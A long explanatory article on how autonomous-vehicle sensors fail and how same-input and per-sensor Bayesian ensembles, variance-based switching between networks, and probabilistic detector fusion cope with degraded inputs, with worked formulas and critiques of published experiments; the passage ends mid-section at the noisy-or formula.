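# Ensembles for tolerating sensor failures in autonomous vehicles, and how Bayesian ensembles behave on degraded inputs

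## How vehicle sensors fail, and what an ensemble can do about it

An autonomous vehicle is a road vehicle that can drive itself for some or all of a journey. Its sensors measure the surroundings, perception software turns the measurements into a list of objects and a position on a map, a planner picks a path, and a controller steers and brakes. Driverless vehicles usually carry cameras, LiDAR (which measures distance with laser light), radar, and a receiver for GPS or another satellite positioning system. Each type of sensor data is called a modality, and fusion means combining data, internal features or outputs from several sensors into one estimate.

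Sensors break, get dirty and drift out of alignment, and every later processing step depends on them. Some remedies replace the single perception model with an ensemble of several models, whose outputs the vehicle averages or chooses between. How much this helps depends on how the sensor failed and, above all, on whether the models share that sensor.

### What the sensors measure and how they go wrong

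Cameras capture colour, texture and lettering, so they are usually used to tell a cyclist from a signpost. A single camera does not measure distance, so software has to infer it from cues such as apparent size. Iqbal, Massoud and Noureldin (2026), in *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving*, warn that a network can output a wrong distance with high confidence when the scene is unlike its training data. Faults can also arise at every stage between the lens and the data cable. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, list cracked lenses that scatter light, dead pixels that leave fixed dots, broken colour filters, and crashed driver software that stops the data altogether. Low sun can saturate the image, fog removes contrast, and raindrops or condensation cover the glass. LED traffic lights pulse rapidly, and a short exposure can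 fall in the off phase, so the camera records a lit signal as dark. This fault is easy to overlook because the rest of the picture looks normal.

A LiDAR sends out laser pulses and times their return. The distance to an object is R = cτ/2, where c is the speed of light and τ is the round-trip time, so an echo after half a microsecond comes from an object 75 metres away. Many such distances form a point cloud, which shows the surfaces around the vehicle in three dimensions and does not depend on daylight. As the laser diode ages, its power falls and distant objects disappear from the cloud. Wear in the scanning mechanism narrows the field of view, and failing timing electronics lose whole frames. Fog, rain and snow scatter the pulses, wet asphalt absorbs them so the ground is missing from the cloud, and pulses from other vehicles' LiDARs add false points.

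Radar transmits radio waves a few millimetres long and measures the distance, speed and direction of whatever reflects them. Darkness hardly affects it and fog only slightly, but its angular resolution is coarse. Its typical errors are interference from other radars and ghost targets, which appear when a wave bounces off a wall or barrier before returning. Water or dirt on the cover weakens the signal, and a failing amplifier makes the radar less likely to detect objects. Possenti and colleagues found far fewer studies of radar faults than of camera or LiDAR faults, so radar's good reputation in bad weather is partly due to its other weaknesses having been studied less.

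A global navigation satellite system (GNSS) receiver measures its distance to at least four satellites and computes its own position from them, without observing the road (Matos, Bernardino and colleagues, *A Survey on Sensor Failures in Autonomous Vehicles*, 2024). Three distances would be enough if the receiver's clock were perfect, and the fourth corrects the clock. Tall buildings block some signals and reflect others, and a reflected signal has travelled further than the receiver assumes. *Reduction of Multipath Effect in GNSS Positioning* (2024) puts a low-cost receiver's error usually at several metres, but at up to hundreds of metres in dense cities. *Predicting GNSS Availability in Urban Canyons* (2026) treats poor reception as predictable, because a three-dimensional model of the streets shows which satellites a receiver can receive signals from at each location.

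Satellite positioning signals disappear underground. Inertial sensors (accelerometers and gyroscopes) can then keep estimating the vehicle's position, but *Radar/INS Integration and Map Matching for Land Vehicle Navigation in Urban Environments* (2023) notes that their output drifts rapidly, especially in cheap units. People can also jam the satellite signal or broadcast a counterfeit one (spoofing). *Sensors in Self-Driving Vehicles* (2026) concludes that a vehicle has to recognise spoofed signals and switch to positioning by inertial sensors, cameras or LiDAR, which already involves choosing between estimates from different sensors.

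A working sensor can also point the wrong way. Iqbal and colleagues calculate that if vibration turns a camera one degree relative to the LiDAR, a point 100 metres ahead shifts sideways by 1.75 metres, about half the width of a traffic lane. Fusion software may then match a pedestrian in the camera image to LiDAR points from another object. Clock errors cause the same problem. At 30 metres per second, a vehicle travels 3 metres in a tenth of a second, so measurements with mismatched timestamps put one object in two places.

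Possenti and colleagues sort all of these by root cause into five classes:

- hardware faults, such as a weakened laser diode or a dead pixel;
- environmental faults, such as fog, glare or mud on the lens;
- calibration faults, such as the one-degree turn;
- software faults inside the sensor, such as lost data packets;
- synergistic faults, in which several causes interact, as when a misaligned LiDAR also has to work in fog.

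An older scheme, from *Fault Detection, Isolation, Identification and Recovery (FDIIR) Methods for Automotive Perception Sensors* (Goelles, Schlager and Muckenhuber, 2020), has seven classes, including a separate one for deliberate attacks but none for combinations. Research has not covered the classes evenly. Goelles and colleagues reviewed 95 publications on LiDAR faults, up to the end of 2019, of which 46 mentioned unfavourable environmental conditions and two covered mounting problems. Six years later, Possenti and colleagues still describe the public datasets as weighted towards weather. To fill the gap, they released 94 routines for fault injection, which means deliberately adding sensor faults in a test to see how the system responds. The routines alter recorded data to imitate symptoms, and the accompanying examples show the altered data, but neither shows how often the faults occur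 on the road.

### Failure, degradation and distribution shift

Researchers use "fault" and "failure" in several ways. Matos and colleagues count any departure from correct service as a failure. By this definition, an ultrasonic parking sensor has failed if interference from neighbouring sensors makes it give a wrong reading, but its inability to detect an object 100 metres away is only a limitation, because its specified range is 2 metres. *Potential Sources of Sensor Data Anomalies for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2024) separates faulty sensors from healthy ones that cannot work properly in their surroundings. Two safety standards divide hazards in a similar way. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics, and ISO 21448 covers hazards from equipment that works as designed but is inadequate for the conditions.

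How well an ensemble handles a sensor failure depends less on the cause than on how much information about the scene still arrives and whether the models were trained on similar data. Three terms describe these conditions.

- **Sensor failure**: a sensor delivers no data, or data unrelated to the scene. Example: the camera's driver software has crashed and no images come.
- **Sensor degradation**: a sensor still delivers data, but part of the information is lost or distorted. Example: an ageing LiDAR no longer registers cars beyond 60 metres.
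- **Distribution shift**: the inputs in use differ from those in training, whether or not a sensor is at fault. Example: a clean camera films a herd of cattle, and the network's training images all came from city streets.

Fog often causes both degradation and distribution shift. It removes information by lowering the image's contrast, and if every training image came from a clear day, the foggy image is also unlike anything the network was trained on. Training on foggy images reduces the distribution shift, but no amount of training can recover a car that the fog hides completely. A benchmark that adds artificial fog to clear-weather recordings tests both effects together, so its score alone does not show how much each one contributes.

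Identifying the cause of bad data is harder still. Zhao and colleagues point out that one symptom can have several causes, so the data alone are often not enough to identify the right one. For example, a sparse point cloud could result from fog, a dirty sensor window, a weak laser or an empty road.

### Models that share a sensor and models that do not

The models in a same-input ensemble all receive the same sensor data, while each model in a per-sensor ensemble receives data from a different sensor. The two designs protect against different problems, and a vehicle can combine them by running several models on each sensor's data.

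Suppose five networks receive images from one camera, and mud covers the part of the lens through which a pedestrian would appear. The camera then delivers the same image whether or not the pedestrian is there, so each network's output is the same in both cases, and so is any average, vote or weighting of the five. Adding networks, training them better or weighting them differently cannot recover the missing information. The networks can still make an informed guess from context. A zebra crossing beside the muddy patch makes a pedestrian more likely, and earlier frames may show a person approaching. If the mud leaves one leg visible, the image still contains some information about the pedestrian, and the average of the five outputs may well be more accurate than a single one.

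The five networks may disagree when an image is degraded. Training on clean images pushes them towards similar answers on clean images but puts little constraint on their answers to a muddy one. Software can measure the disagreement and raise an alarm. The alarm is not dependable, because the networks learned from the same examples and may all have learned to treat a dark, featureless patch as empty road, in which case they agree and are all wrong. Corbière (2022) writes in *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* that modern networks tend to give over-confident predictions in unfamiliar situations when they ought to abstain, so agreement between five such networks is weak evidence that the road is clear.

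A LiDAR behind a separate window may still receive echoes from the pedestrian, and a per-sensor ensemble can use them. In the Intel industry paper *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, Weast (2020) uses the example of mud on a front camera to argue against the common design in which one channel fuses all the sensors and needs all of them to work. Weast proposes one channel with only cameras and another with radar and LiDAR, each able to drive the car alone. Matos and colleagues settle on redundancy because no other countermeasure in their survey, such as calibration or fusion, makes up for the complete loss of a sensor.

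Separate channels have drawbacks. Goelles and colleagues say cost limits the use of duplicate sensors in cars, although such sensors are standard in aviation and the military. Each channel also gives up information that fusion would normally supply, such as the LiDAR's exact distance to an object that the camera has classified. The vehicle needs a rule for when the channels disagree, and a bad rule can pick the broken sensor. Separate channels also protect the vehicle only as long as they fail independently. In a common-cause failure, one event makes several supposedly redundant components fail together.

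### Bayesian averaging, Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles

An ordinary neural network has one fixed set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead. The distribution starts as a prior, which expresses what is plausible before any data, and the training data turn it into a posterior, which gives more probability to weights that fit the data well. Bayesian model averaging then averages the predictions over all weight settings, each weighted by its posterior probability given the training data. A modern network has millions of weights, so nobody can carry out this average exactly, and practical methods use a finite number M of weight settings:

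p(y | x) ≈ (1/M) × [ p(y | x, w₁) + p(y | x, w₂) + … + p(y | x, w_M) ]

Here x is the input, such as an image, y is a possible answer, such as "pedestrian", and each w is one complete set of weights. If the M sets of weights are random draws from the posterior, the result approaches the exact Bayesian average as M grows. Practical methods differ mainly in how they obtain these sets.

Monte Carlo dropout, which Gal and Ghahramani proposed in 2016, needs only one trained network, so training takes little computation. The software runs the network several times on the same input, switches off a different random selection of its internal units each time, and treats the spread of the outputs as approximate Bayesian uncertainty. However, the spread depends on the proportion of units the designer chooses to switch off, and all the runs use the same trained weights. A deep ensemble, in the form Lakshminarayanan,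 Pritzel and Blundell introduced in 2017, averages the predictions of networks trained separately from different random starting weights. Five networks need five times the training of one and about five times the computation on the road. When their networks receive the same data, both methods are same-input methods, as is Bayesian averaging itself, so a muddy lens limits all of them in the same way.

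"Dropout" can also mean sensor dropout, which has nothing to do with uncertainty. Sensor dropout removes all of one sensor's data, during training to build tolerance or during testing to measure it. A sentence such as "the detector was robust to dropout" may use the word in either sense. Possenti and colleagues use "LiDAR dropouts" in a third sense, for artificial gaps that researchers insert into LiDAR recordings.

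Researchers disagree about whether a deep ensemble counts as Bayesian. Wilson and Izmailov argued in 2020 that it is approximately Bayesian. Each separately trained network settles on weights that fit the data well, where the posterior tends to be high, and different starting points lead to different solutions. Averaging several distinct solutions may then come closer to the full Bayesian average than averaging many samples taken around one solution. The argument against is that the networks are end points of an optimisation, not random draws from a posterior, and that the average weights them equally whatever their posterior probability. Adding more networks brings the result closer to the average outcome of training, which may differ from the Bayesian average. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented the method as an alternative to Bayesian neural networks. The disagreement matters in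 practice because a proof about exact Bayesian averaging, favourable or not, does not automatically hold for a deep ensemble.

The spread between networks also helps distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and more training data would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the right model, which more training data could reduce. If five networks each give a probability of 0.5 that a grey shape is a pedestrian, they agree that the image is ambiguous, and the uncertainty is aleatoric. If they instead give 0.9, 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.6, the average is still 0.5, but the disagreement points to epistemic uncertainty. The average alone can't distinguish these cases, but a variance formula can quantify both kinds of uncertainty from the individual outputs.

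When mud blocks a lens, the resulting uncertainty can shift from epistemic to aleatoric as the networks train on more muddy images. Networks that never saw such images in training may disagree, which counts as epistemic uncertainty. After training on enough of them, the networks may all output the same middling probability for whatever is behind the mud. The epistemic uncertainty has then shrunk, but the aleatoric uncertainty remains because the mud still hides the pedestrian. An alarm that responds only to disagreement would then fail to detect the dirty lens.

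### Staying accurate, noticing the fault, driving safely

A result about "robustness" can mean that perception stays accurate under a fault, that the system notices the fault, or that the vehicle drives safely despite it. Achieving one of these does not guarantee the others.

Fusion methods that give degraded data less weight can keep the output accurate, but Possenti and colleagues criticize them for not identifying which sensor is broken or what is wrong with it. The vehicle keeps driving with less redundancy than its designers intended, and if a second fault occurs, there may be no backup.

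A system can also notice a fault that it cannot correct. In *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis*, Aher (2026) built a monitor that computes a health score between 0 and 1 from a single image. The monitor does not help detect cars or pedestrians. Aher applied twelve artificial degradations to driving images, raised the severity of each from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and ran YOLOv8, a common object detector, on the same images. Seven of the degradations became severe enough to lower the detector's accuracy score by a fifth. For those seven, the health score fell below its warning level of 0.8 at a severity that was, on average, 0.47 lower than the severity at which the detector lost that fifth. The detector's own confidence gave no advance warning. The monitor's lead was only 0.1 for motion blur, and a lead in severity does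 not show how much time a driver or a backup system would gain. The monitor also gave warnings for the other five degradations, which never reduced accuracy by that much, so a vehicle that slowed down at every warning would often do so unnecessarily.

Goelles and colleagues divide noticing a fault into three steps. Detection establishes that a fault exists, isolation finds where it is, and identification estimates how severe it is. Recovery, such as wiping the sensor cover clean, comes afterwards. Disagreement among ensemble members that share the same input can at best detect a fault. Disagreement between a camera model and a LiDAR model shows that at least one of them is wrong, but not which one. A third sensor can break the tie if it observes the same part of the scene and does not share the fault.

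Weast argues that a sensing error matters only if it changes what the car should do, so missing the car in front matters but missing an object 50 metres off the side of the road does not. Weast also treats false alarms as mainly a matter of comfort, provided that other drivers keep a safe distance. That is a lot to assume on a busy motorway, where a car that stops suddenly for an object that isn't there can be hit from behind.

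Conversely, a small sensor error can grow as it passes through the driving software. Iqbal and colleagues reason through a hypothetical case in which the one-degree camera error causes fusion to pair a pedestrian with the wrong LiDAR points. The tracking software then reports the pedestrian's position with too little uncertainty, the predicted path is too narrow, and the planner accepts a gap in traffic that is riskier than it calculates. Matos and colleagues report an experiment in which researchers injected camera failures in CARLA, a driving simulator, and the simulated cars collided even with some countermeasures in place. A car with poor perception can still be safe if it detects its limits well enough to slow down or stop in time. Only a test that includes the planner and the controller can show whether it does.

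### The measures

Four measures recur in studies of ensembles for driving. All four judge outputs against labelled data, and none of them counts collisions.

**Mean average precision (mAP)** scores object detection, and higher is better. Precision is the share of reported objects that are real, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector reports. A detector gives each object a confidence score. Lowering the threshold for accepting an object raises recall and usually reduces precision. Average precision is the area under the resulting precision-recall curve, and mAP is its mean over object classes. The value depends on what counts as a match, which in many benchmarks is a minimum overlap between the reported box and the true one, so mAP figures from different benchmarks are not comparable. The measure uses confidence scores only to rank detections, so halving all of a detector's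 scores would not change its mAP.

**The nuScenes detection score (NDS)** belongs to nuScenes, a public dataset of camera, LiDAR and radar recordings from Boston and Singapore. On nuScenes a detection matches an object if their centres on the ground lie close enough together, and mAP averages over limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. The score combines mAP with five average errors, for position, size, orientation, velocity and attributes (for example, whether a car is parked or moving):

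NDS = (1/10) × [ 5 × mAP + the sum over the five errors of (1 − min(1, error)) ]

With an mAP of 0.60 and all five errors at 0.30, NDS is 0.65. If a fault lowers mAP to 0.40 and the errors stay the same, NDS falls by only half as much, to 0.55. The errors are measured only on objects that the detector found, so a missed pedestrian lowers mAP but adds nothing to the position error. NDS can therefore make the loss of a sensor look milder than mAP does.

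**Expected calibration error (ECE)** measures calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The evaluator sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size. If a network makes 100 predictions at 90 percent confidence and 70 are right, the gap in that bin is 0.20. An ECE of zero is ideal, but a low ECE does not make a model useful. A model that always predicted the overall frequency of pedestrians would have almost no calibration error but could not detect any. Calibration on clean data is also weak evidence of calibration in fog.

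**Negative log-likelihood (NLL)** is the average of −ln(p) over the test set, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct answer. Lower is better. For a single example, −ln(p) is 0.11 when p is 0.9, 0.69 when p is 0.5, and 4.6 when p is 0.01. A few confident mistakes can therefore dominate the average, which makes NLL sensitive to the kind of error that a blocked or noisy sensor causes. NLL depends on both accuracy and calibration, so a change in NLL alone does not show which of them changed.

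## A car that switches between sensor-specific Bayesian networks

An ensemble with one model per sensor needs a rule for choosing which model to follow when one may be wrong. In *Ensemble Bayesian Decision Making with Redundant Deep Perceptual Control Policies*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2018) tried a very simple rule on a one-fifth-scale car at Georgia Tech. Three Bayesian neural networks each compute a steering command from a different sensor, and the car follows the command with the lowest variance. The work appeared at a machine learning conference in 2019.

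Conventional fault detection checks a sensor's readings before any network uses them, so engineers have to know in advance what a healthy sensor outputs. Lee and colleagues wanted to detect faults without that knowledge, by looking for a rise in a network's uncertainty. Uncertainty can also be used to rank backups that run on different hardware and software, which designers find hard to rank in advance. The car recalculates this ranking with every command.

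### Three networks and one expert

The networks learned to imitate an expert controller, which drove the car around an oval track for 100 laps, always in the same direction, aiming for the middle of the track at 5 metres per second. The expert was a model predictive controller that used the GPS state. This type of controller plans a short trajectory from a model of the car's motion, carries out only the first command, and then plans again. During the laps, the car recorded the GPS state and the images from its left and right cameras, and each network learned to reproduce the expert's commands from its own sensor's recordings.

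The GPS network receives seven numbers: two for position and one each for heading, roll, forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate. It is small, with four layers. The two camera networks receive images of 64 by 128 pixels and have about 30 million weights each.

*Safe end-to-end imitation learning for model predictive control* (2018), from the same group earlier that year, used a single camera network in a simulator. The network gave control back to the expert when an unfamiliar obstacle raised its uncertainty. The ensemble replaces the expert with other networks, which matters for GPS faults because the expert also needs GPS.

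### How a network outputs its own variance

Each network has two outputs, a steering command û and a variance σ̂². The recordings contain the expert's command u\*, but nothing in them states the correct variance. The network learns it through the loss, the quantity that training minimises:

L = (u\* − û)² / (2σ̂²) + ½ log σ̂²

A large variance reduces the penalty for an error in the first term but increases the second term. Suppose the squared error in some situation is always 4. A variance of 1 gives a loss of 2.0, a variance of 4 gives the minimum, 1.2, and a variance of 16 gives 1.5. *Visual-based Autonomous Driving Deployment from a Stochastic and Uncertainty-aware Perspective* (Tai, Yun and colleagues, 2019) derives the general result by setting the derivative to zero. If the same input occurs many times with conflicting labels, the best variance is the average squared error, and the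 natural command to output is the mean of the labels. In practice the network outputs log σ̂², which avoids dividing by zero.

This variance is aleatoric. For the epistemic part, Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo dropout, with a method called Concrete Dropout that tunes the proportion of switched-off units automatically. The car's onboard graphics card managed 10 samples from each of the three networks 20 times a second. With K samples, the total variance of network i is

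σᵢ² = [ (1/K) Σ ûₖ² − ((1/K) Σ ûₖ)² ] + (1/K) Σ σ̂ₖ²

The bracket is the spread of the K steering commands, which is the epistemic part. The last term is the average of the K aleatoric variances. Each network's command is the mean of its K samples, and the car uses the command from the network with the smallest σᵢ².

This example of one choice between networks uses invented numbers and only four samples per network. The car is in a left-hand bend and the GPS position is wrong. Steering is in degrees, positive to the left.

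| Network | Steering samples | Mean | Epistemic | Aleatoric | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | 2, 14, −8, 8 | 4 | 66 | 4 | 70 |
| Left camera | 9, 11, 10, 10 | 10 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Right camera | 8, 12, 11, 9 | 10 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4 |

The left-camera network has the lowest total, so the car steers 10 degrees left. With the GPS network alone, the car would have steered 4 degrees and run wide.

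### The case against averaging

The car could instead average the three commands, giving each a weight inversely proportional to its variance. In the example this gives 9.9 degrees, almost the same as selection. Lee and colleagues rejected averaging because some situations have more than one good answer. Suppose one network steers left around an obstacle in the middle of the road, another steers right, and their variances are about equal. Either command is safe, but the average would steer the car straight into the obstacle.

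The objection is sound, but selection only partly answers it, because each network also averages internally. If the expert passed similar obstacles on the left half the time and on the right half the time, the loss above pushes a network towards the mean of the two, which is straight ahead, with a large variance. Selection then helps only if another network predicts one side with a smaller variance. Selection can also alternate between networks when their variances are nearly equal, because small changes in the input can reverse the order of the variances from one command to the next. A car that receives "left" and "right" in turn, 20 times a second, travels roughly straight.

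Lee and colleagues did not test the argument in their experiments. The oval was empty, so the car had nothing to pass on either side, and they did not run an averaging version for comparison.

### The fault tests

The software simulated broken sensors with two kinds of artificial noise. It replaced the GPS position with random positions that appeared to lie outside the track, which is sensor failure in the sense used here, at least for the position. It also drew rows of grey bars across the camera images to imitate electrical interference. This was sensor degradation, because part of the scene stayed visible between the bars.

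Each network on its own drove the car on clean data until the battery ran out. When noise was added to a network's sensor after four clean laps, the car crashed promptly in all 10 of that network's runs.

The ensemble then drove three runs of 17 laps without a crash. In each run, the noise affected GPS on laps 5 and 6, the left camera on laps 9 and 10, and both cameras on laps 13 and 14. One passage in the paper describes the last fault as affecting only the right camera, but the results list both. Each network steered for the following share of the time.

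| Network | No fault | GPS noise | Left-camera noise | Noise on both cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | 73.4% | 22.7% | 72.5% | 83.6% |
| Left camera | 13.9% | 42.7% | 10.0% | 8.1% |
| Right camera | 12.7% | 34.6% | 17.5% | 8.3% |

The result was clearest for the GPS fault. The variance of the GPS network rose by orders of magnitude, and the camera networks took over 77.3% of the time on laps where the GPS network alone would probably have crashed. The rule switched to a working sensor without being given any description of GPS faults.

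The camera results are much weaker evidence. The GPS network did most of the driving anyway and could complete laps alone, so a car with no cameras would probably have passed the camera tests, which made up 12 of the 18 laps with faults. GPS never failed at the same time as either camera.

The noise was also frequent but not continuous, which makes the usage figures harder to interpret. If the rule never selected a noisy GPS reading, and otherwise selected GPS as often as usual, the drop in GPS use from 73.4% to 22.7% would mean that noise was present about 69% of the time. The same proportion of noise on the left camera should have cut its use from 13.9% to about 4%, but its use fell only to 10.0%. Either the camera noise was rarer, or the car sometimes steered by noisy images. Lee and colleagues do not report how often the noise was present, so it is unclear which explanation is right.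 The second is plausible because they report that the camera network's uncertainty only doubled under noise.

Eighteen laps are also very few for a claim about safety. If the laps were independent and each had a crash probability p, the chance of finishing all 18 would be (1 − p)¹⁸. That chance is 5% when p is about 0.15, so the result is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a crash on up to 15% of laps with a fault. For GPS noise alone, with six laps, the limit is 39%. The laps were not really independent, since all of them used the same three networks on the same track. The tests still support the comparison with single networks, which crashed every time, but they can't show that the ensemble's crash rate is low.

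### When the lowest variance belongs to the wrong network

The rule compares variances from different networks as if they were on one scale, but nothing in the training ensures that they are. Lee and colleagues attribute the GPS network's dominance largely to its simpler structure and input, which leave it with a smaller variance after training. They also suggest that the left camera beat the right one because the car always drove anticlockwise and the left camera saw the inner edge of the track more often. By the first explanation, a network's variance reflects its design as much as its accuracy, so a camera network could steer better than the GPS network and still have the higher variance in nearly every comparison.

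Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation*, faced the same problem with a camera network and a LiDAR network. They divided each variance by its average on clean data, so that a value of 1 meant "normal for this output". They also doubted the loss that Lee and colleagues used, which ties the variance to the size of the training error, because a badly damaged image may contain too little information to learn from in this way. They therefore trained their networks on artificial faults of known severity, with a target variance that rose with the severity. For most outputs, the target for a completely destroyed part of the input was about 20 times the clean variance.

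Lee's networks were never trained on faults, so their variance on a noisy image depends on how they extrapolate. A network can extrapolate to a wrong answer with low variance, and the rule would then select it. This would happen even if the other two networks both steered the opposite way, because the rule compares only variances, not commands.

*Perceptual Attention-based Predictive Control* (Lee, Zakharov and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up from the same group, measured how far the car was from unfamiliar objects on the track when the network's variance crossed an alarm threshold. The older design, of the same type as the ensemble's camera networks, raised the alarm at average distances of 0.26 to 0.67 metres for the three objects on the real track. At 5 metres per second, that leaves less than a seventh of a second before the car reaches the object. A new network that focuses on the part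 of the image the car is heading towards raised the alarm at 10 to 13 metres. But it produced no useful signal for a drinks can in simulation or a detergent container on the real track, although both were inside that part of the image.

In the 2019 follow-up, the epistemic variance reacted strongly to unfamiliar objects, while the aleatoric variance hardly changed. The ensemble adds the two, which can dilute the more useful epistemic signal. The follow-up's alarm threshold was 3 to 10 times the highest variance in normal driving, so the doubling that Lee and colleagues measured under camera noise would not have reached it.

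On a real road, the rule could make the car respond to a correct warning by driving towards an obstacle. If the obstacle is unfamiliar, a camera network's variance rises, as it should. The GPS network receives only the car's position and motion, so its variance stays low, and the car switches to the one network that cannot detect the obstacle. This can't happen on an empty oval, because position alone is enough to steer correctly there.

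Tai and colleagues avoid the problem of different scales by applying the same selection rule to a single network. Their software redraws a camera image taken in heavy rain as three versions, each in the style of a different kind of weather from the training data. The network computes commands and variances for each version, and the car uses the commands with the lowest variance. In the CARLA simulator, on routes with traffic and pedestrians, the car completed 60.0% of its trips, compared with 50.1% when the software redrew each image in only one style. Because all the versions come from one camera, this method is closer to a same-input ensemble and offers no protection if the camera fails.

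### Switching and mixing since 2018

Lee and colleagues left for future work how to keep the car stable while control passes between networks and whether smooth mixing would work better than switching.

Control theorists have studied the first question mostly for linear systems, which are much simpler than a car with neural networks. *Learn and Control while Switching* (2022) notes that rapid switching can make a system's state grow explosively, so it assumes a minimum average time between switches. Lee's rule has no such minimum and can change networks with every command.

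One remedy is to stay with a controller for a while after switching to it. *Safe and Efficient Switching Controller Design for Partially Observed Linear-Gaussian Systems* (2022) pairs a learned controller with a cautious fallback, which takes over for a fixed number of steps when their commands differ by more than a set threshold. Unlike Lee's rule, this method uses the disagreement between commands. It also requires a fallback with a proof of stability, which none of Lee's three networks has.

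Giving the controller memory is another possible remedy. *Mode-Prefix-Based Control of Switched Linear Systems with Applications to Fault Tolerance* (2025) includes an example in which two of three sensors start producing only noise partway through a ten-step run. A controller with memory kept the system within its calculated worst-case limit in every simulated run, while a controller without memory let the system exceed the limit at least once. The amount of computation required becomes very large as the number of possible switching patterns grows.

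Methods that mix controllers' commands have had to deal with the left-or-right problem. *Bayesian Controller Fusion* (2021) describes each controller's command as a bell curve and multiplies the curves, which averages the commands weighted by the inverse of their variances. If one controller steers 10 degrees left and another 10 degrees right, each with a variance of 2, the product is straight ahead with a variance of 1. The formula assigns more certainty to this collision course than to either safe command. *Bayesian Gaussian mixture model for robotic policy imitation* (2019) warns that a single bell curve can be harmful when the options are clearly separate, and instead multiplies mixtures of several curves, which can keep "left" and "right" apart. Multiplying two mixtures of 25 curves each took about 3 milliseconds on an ordinary computer, well within the 50 milliseconds that Lee's car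 had for each command. The car would still need a rule for choosing one of the mixture's peaks.

Two MIT-led projects with a full-size Toyota Prius used uncertainty to blend steering commands. Amini, Soleimany and colleagues (2018), in *Spatial Uncertainty Sampling for End to End Control*, proposed giving a human driver's steering more weight as the network's variance rises, which works only if someone is at the wheel. Liu, Amini and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient and Robust LiDAR-Based End-to-End Navigation*, blended a network's own predictions without human input. Their network predicts the steering for the car's current position and for points further along the road. When the car reaches a point, it averages the current prediction with the earlier ones for that point, giving uncertain predictions less weight. Because all the predictions come from one network, their uncertainties are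 easier to compare than those of Lee's three networks. The method reduced the number of human takeovers when the LiDAR failed. It can cover only a short fault, because the earlier predictions run out once the car has travelled the distance that the network predicts ahead.

The newest of these systems, from Tao and colleagues in August 2026, adjusts the weight given to each sensor instead of switching. It reduces the weight of damaged regions within each sensor's data, then divides the weight between camera and LiDAR so that each always gets at least 15%. Both steps act on the networks' internal features before any steering command exists, and the approach is related to the learned routing used with expert decoders. Tao and colleagues compared the system on 36 simulated routes in CARLA with TransFuser, an established camera and LiDAR system whose fusion does not account for sensor health.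 The driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for infractions, up to a maximum of 100.

| Fault | Equal weights | TransFuser | Adjustable trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 14.7 | 32.1 | 42.6 |
| LiDAR | 16.2 | 36.4 | 44.9 |
| Both | 10.8 | 24.5 | 38.2 |

Unlike Lee's tests, these include faults on every sensor at once. The faults came from the same catalogue used in training, although some were more severe. Tao and colleagues did not test other fusion methods designed for faulty sensors. Even the best scores are low in absolute terms.

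The scale problem also remained after the normalisation. When the LiDAR lost all usable data, its variance rose to 58 times its clean value and trust in it fell by 0.47. The equivalent camera fault raised the camera's variance to 37 times its clean value, but trust in the camera fell by only 0.11. When both sensors were degraded, the weight on the camera kept rising as its images got worse, because the LiDAR's variance rose faster. For complete outages, Tao and colleagues recommend adding a separate sensor-health signal or a fallback, which brings back the kind of check that Lee and colleagues had hoped to make unnecessary.

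## Combining detectors with probability rules when one input is bad

Choosing the network with the lowest variance discards whatever the other networks found. A vehicle can instead use a fixed formula to combine the probabilities from each sensor's detector. *Multimodal Object Detection via Probabilistic Ensembling* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2021) used a product derived from Bayes' rule and called the method ProbEn. *UNO* (Uncertainty-aware Noisy-Or; Tian, Cheung and colleagues, 2019) first reduced the confidence of any network whose input looked abnormal, then combined the outputs with a formula called noisy-or. Neither formula has trainable weights, so engineers can add or remove a sensor without retraining the other detectors.

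### Deriving the product rule

Let y be the answer (pedestrian or no pedestrian), x₁ a colour image and x₂ a thermal image of the same place. The product rule assumes that the two images are conditionally independent given y. This means that once someone knows whether a pedestrian is there, the colour image is no further help in predicting the thermal image:

p(x₁, x₂ | y) = p(x₁ | y) × p(x₂ | y)

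Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each answer, up to a scaling factor that makes the probabilities add up to 1 (the sign ∝ means "proportional to"):

p(y | x₁, x₂) ∝ p(x₁ | y) × p(x₂ | y) × p(y)

A detector outputs p(y | x₁), the probability of a pedestrian given the image, and not p(x₁ | y). But Bayes' rule for a single sensor makes p(x₁ | y) proportional to p(y | x₁) / p(y). Substituting this for both sensors gives the rule that ProbEn uses:

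p(y | x₁, x₂) ∝ p(y | x₁) × p(y | x₂) / p(y)

Each detector's output already includes the prior p(y), so multiplying two outputs counts the prior twice, and dividing by p(y) removes the extra copy. With a prior of 0.5, the rule multiplies the detectors' odds. If one detector outputs 0.7 (odds of 7 to 3) and the other outputs 0.8 (odds of 4 to 1), the combined odds are 28 to 3, a probability of about 0.90.

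If the thermal camera delivers no image, the correct procedure is to sum over every image it could have delivered. For each answer y, the probabilities p(x₂ | y) of those images add up to 1, so the thermal factor disappears and p(y | x₁) remains. Entering the prior as the thermal detector's output has the same effect, because it cancels the p(y) in the denominator.

A corrupted sensor does not drop out in this way. Suppose the thermal images are pure noise. Noise is equally likely with and without a pedestrian, so the thermal detector should again contribute only the prior. But the detector was trained on clean images and may output 0.1 or 0.9 for noise, and the formula multiplies that number in as if it were evidence. The system therefore needs a separate check to detect that the sensor is broken.

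### Averaging, the product and noisy-or compared

Noisy-or comes from models of cause and effect. It gives the probability that at least one of several causes produces an effect, if each can do so alone and none interferes with the others. For two detectors it is

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂)

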